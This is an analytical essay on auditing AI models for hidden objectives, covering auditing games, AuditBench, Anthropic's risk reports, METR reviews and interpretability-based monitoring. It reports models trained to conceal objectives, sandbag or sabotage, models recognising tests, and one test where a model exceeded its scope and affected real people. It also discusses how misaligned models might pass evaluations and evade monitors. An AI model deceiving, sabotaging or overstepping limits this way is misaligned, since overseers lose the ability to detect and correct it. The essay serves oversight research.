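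In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic carried out a version of Grosse's validation step. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 errors in the reward models that score responses during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this.

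The model also exploited the five errors the researchers had held back, and new ones it learned about only during testing. A collection of 47 separate habits would not have extended to the new errors, so the researchers describe the model as having a single objective, doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows the ratings are wrong.

Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

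This is good evidence that an audit can discover a hidden objective, but much weaker evidence about how often audits succeed. If each team independently has probability p of succeeding, all three succeed with probability p³, which is at least 5% for any p above 37%. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 37%, and at that rate a search that finds nothing would reduce the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of only about 1.6. This calculation applies to further teams searching the same model. For other hidden objectives the sample is a single model, and one success is compatible with a success rate of just 5%.

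The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published in 2026 later let AI agents find this objective without the training data. But the original game included no unmodified model, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report an objective that didn't exist.

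A larger, more recent test, Anthropic's *AuditBench*, contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, and others only in specific contexts. Access to a model's internals sometimes helped the AI agent that audited the models, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts.

Another auditing game included models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests. Neither behavioural methods nor simple internal ones could reliably distinguish them from weak models. Retraining restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the weak models, so an auditor who relied on it could accuse a harmless model of sandbagging.

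Anthropic has also studied whether its audits would detect a new Claude model that was trying to sabotage the company. Its researchers trained three models that delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers, mostly when Anthropic staff are using them. The researchers didn't train these models to hide their sabotage or evade the audit, so an audit's success rate against them would probably overestimate its success rate against a model that did hide its sabotage.

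### Anthropic's reports, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic made its first full attempt to assess the risk from its own models' misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance.

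They were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, which is a claim about its disposition, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection, which is a claim about its capability. They didn't think these claims were enough, even together, so they also analysed the main ways sabotage could occur and the safeguards against each.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the team recalls that their focus changed dramatically when they worked with a real model. They had already spent more than two years on safety cases, including detailed ones for hypothetical future models, but now they had to establish exactly which security measures and interpretability evidence they had.

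Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the alignment assessment had found no dangerous coherent goals and that the model was unable to undermine the assessment. It supported the second claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. As in Google DeepMind's inability case, a limit on capability made the absence of bad behaviour more informative.

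Anthropic's estimate of the risk then rose as its models improved. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that the company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill lets clients attempt more dangerous climbs.

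The update also made a very broad claim, that Mythos Preview had no undiscovered tendencies that would make misalignment a greater risk. According to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, Anthropic reached this conclusion because its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. The claim is therefore only as strong as the evidence about the assessment's detection rate. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought a test with a model organism had confirmed that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every evaluation. He still believed Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview, and doubted that training had led it to such a strategy.

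### The August 2026 claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. The argument mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and none of its eight main claims is that Anthropic understands how the models work.

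Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because if the models can't hide misbehaviour well, then not having seen a certain kind of misbehaviour is evidence that it isn't happening.

Claim 3 is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. "Pervasive" means affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Four claims support this conclusion.

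| Claim | Basis | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Evidence from inside the models can contribute to Claim 3.4. But that claim covers the whole alignment assessment, including its behavioural tests, and supports only "unlikely". The stronger "very unlikely" comes from combining the assessment with three arguments about how Anthropic trains its models and what earlier training produced. Even if all the evidence for Claim 3.4 came from inside the models, most of the headings under Claim 3 would still not concern such evidence.

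The adder's override falls outside Claim 3 because it is active in only one situation. Claim 4 covers such context-dependent misalignment. Here Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low, which is different from claiming that the misalignment is absent. A product of three probabilities makes the difference clearer:

risk = P(misalignment exists) × P(it leads to a catastrophic attempt) × P(nobody stops the attempt)

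A developer can argue that the product is small without showing that the first factor is small. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but says only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. The safeguards against pervasive misalignment are weaker, so the argument depends more on that misalignment being absent.

Anthropic lists several reasons the assessment might be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, or recognise tests more often. Dangerous tendencies may appear suddenly in larger models, and some context-dependent misalignment may be unusually hard to find. An explanation of the models' mechanisms could in principle reduce all of these uncertainties, so it matters how strong the internal evidence in alignment assessments is.

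### Which standard does the internal evidence meet?

The assessment of Mythos Preview shows most clearly how this evidence is used. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was doing something forbidden, even when nothing in its written reasoning suggested them. The model also sometimes appeared to consider how a grader would score its work without writing this down.

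Such findings can change how people interpret an incident. A model that deletes a file by mistake needs different treatment from one that represents the deletion as a violation it should hide. But finding a representation in the activations, as a probe does, doesn't show that the network uses the information. Without an intervention, this evidence doesn't meet even the localization standard.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example. The model behaved well in tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Lindsey's team used steering, which alters a model's activations, to make it less inclined to think it was being tested, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. This shows that the good behaviour partly depended on a representation of being in a test, so the evidence meets the localization standard for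 those tests. The team didn't isolate a circuit that reproduced the behaviour or match the model's steps to an algorithm, and the safety conclusion didn't require either.

The result was useful because it corrected an estimate. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs normally and 5% when steering makes it less suspicious, the higher figure is probably a better guide to how it behaves in real use. But steering may damage the model in other ways, which researchers can check by steering in random directions as a comparison. It may also remove only some of the model's suspicion.

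The value of internal methods for showing that a model is not misaligned depends on how many misaligned models they catch that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests would expose 80 out of 100 misaligned models. If internal methods would expose half of the other 20, the full audit misses 10. With no false alarms, the likelihood ratio in favour of alignment from a clean result rises from 5 to 10. If the internal methods expose only models that the tests already caught, the ratio remains 5, even if those methods catch many misaligned models when used alone.

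To measure this extra contribution, a developer would need model organisms that pass the behavioural tests, and would then count how many of them the internal methods expose. Model organisms that misbehave openly can't be used for this.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The two reviewers of the 2025 pilot were METR and a team inside Anthropic. Both agreed with the level of risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) used non-public information from Anthropic and its own measurements of the model's capability, based on the length of software tasks it could complete.

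The same split was sharper over the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to be aligned. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

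Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have reported a low risk whether or not its models were dangerous, the report's conclusion is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Barrett and colleagues made the same comparison for DeepMind's case, but here it applies to a whole assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues could still agree with Anthropic's conclusion because they had another reason to believe it.

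A model that can't carry out a long plan in secret is relatively safe whatever its dispositions, but this reason for confidence weakens as models improve. Once a model can carry out such a plan, the safety argument depends on whether it would do so, and the reviewers found the evidence about that inadequate. Redwood Research similarly says that current assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even without considering the assessment.

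The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much greater access when it examined the August report's separate section on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Claims about capability are usually easier to test than claims about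 hidden dispositions, so disagreement even about capability suggests that developers are far from having settled methods.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to, and the institute couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised a test.

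### Anthropic's change of priorities

The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while methods that translate activations into text had proved more tractable.

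Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, someone reading their written reasoning becomes less likely to notice a deceptive plan, and methods for reading activations become more valuable.

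The team also has more incidents to investigate. In a test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the situation influenced its decision.

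Explaining an incident is easier than supporting an absence claim because the investigator already knows which input to run, which action to look for and roughly when the decision occurred. With the adder, they would start from the wrong answer for 7 and 3 and work backwards to the override. Success would show that the method can explain a known failure, but the investigator could use the same method on the other 99 pairs without discovering the failure.

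Monitoring avoids part of this problem. If a monitor reads activations during real use, developers don't have to predict which input will activate a dangerous mechanism, because the monitor is running when that input arrives. Anthropic uses monitors based on its text-producing methods in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These methods can also omit something the model represents, as the natural language autoencoders did with suspicions that the model had itself put in writing. Even a monitor that never misses a dangerous mechanism may raise the alarm too late if the harmful action takes a second and nobody can reverse it.

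Other developers have reached related conclusions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, and DeepMind's inability case relied on behavioural tests. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens written reasoning as a source of evidence but doesn't provide a replacement. OpenAI's test of Astra on past coding tasks was also behavioural.

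### What auditors could demand

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgements.

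Anthropic withholds some details because they could help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets. A developer that published every detail of its monitors would also make them easier to evade. These are good reasons to give some evidence only to outside reviewers, but weaker reasons to withhold a monitor's overall failure rate, which would help the public judge the safeguard without revealing how to defeat it.

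Based on the reviews, an auditor could ask a developer to state its conclusion with and without the internal evidence. If the risk rating would be the same either way, the safety argument doesn't depend on the interpretability work, though that work may still be valuable research. If the rating would change, the auditor knows which experiments to examine most closely.

The auditor should also ask for detection rates from blind tests that include models with nothing hidden. If investigators flag 90% of the models with a hidden objective but also 60% of the harmless ones, a clean result is only four times as likely for a harmless model as for one with a hidden objective (0.4/0.1). A reader who saw only the detection rate might assume there were no false positives and calculate a ratio of 10. Context-dependent objectives need a separate detection rate, because pervasive ones are easier to find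 and could raise the average.

Finally, a developer could state before an assessment which internal finding would stop a release. Grosse's sketch specified such a finding, although nobody knew how to identify the features it relied on. Anthropic judged misalignment unlikely given its alignment assessment, but its statement doesn't name a result that would have led to the opposite conclusion, so an auditor would have to ask for one.
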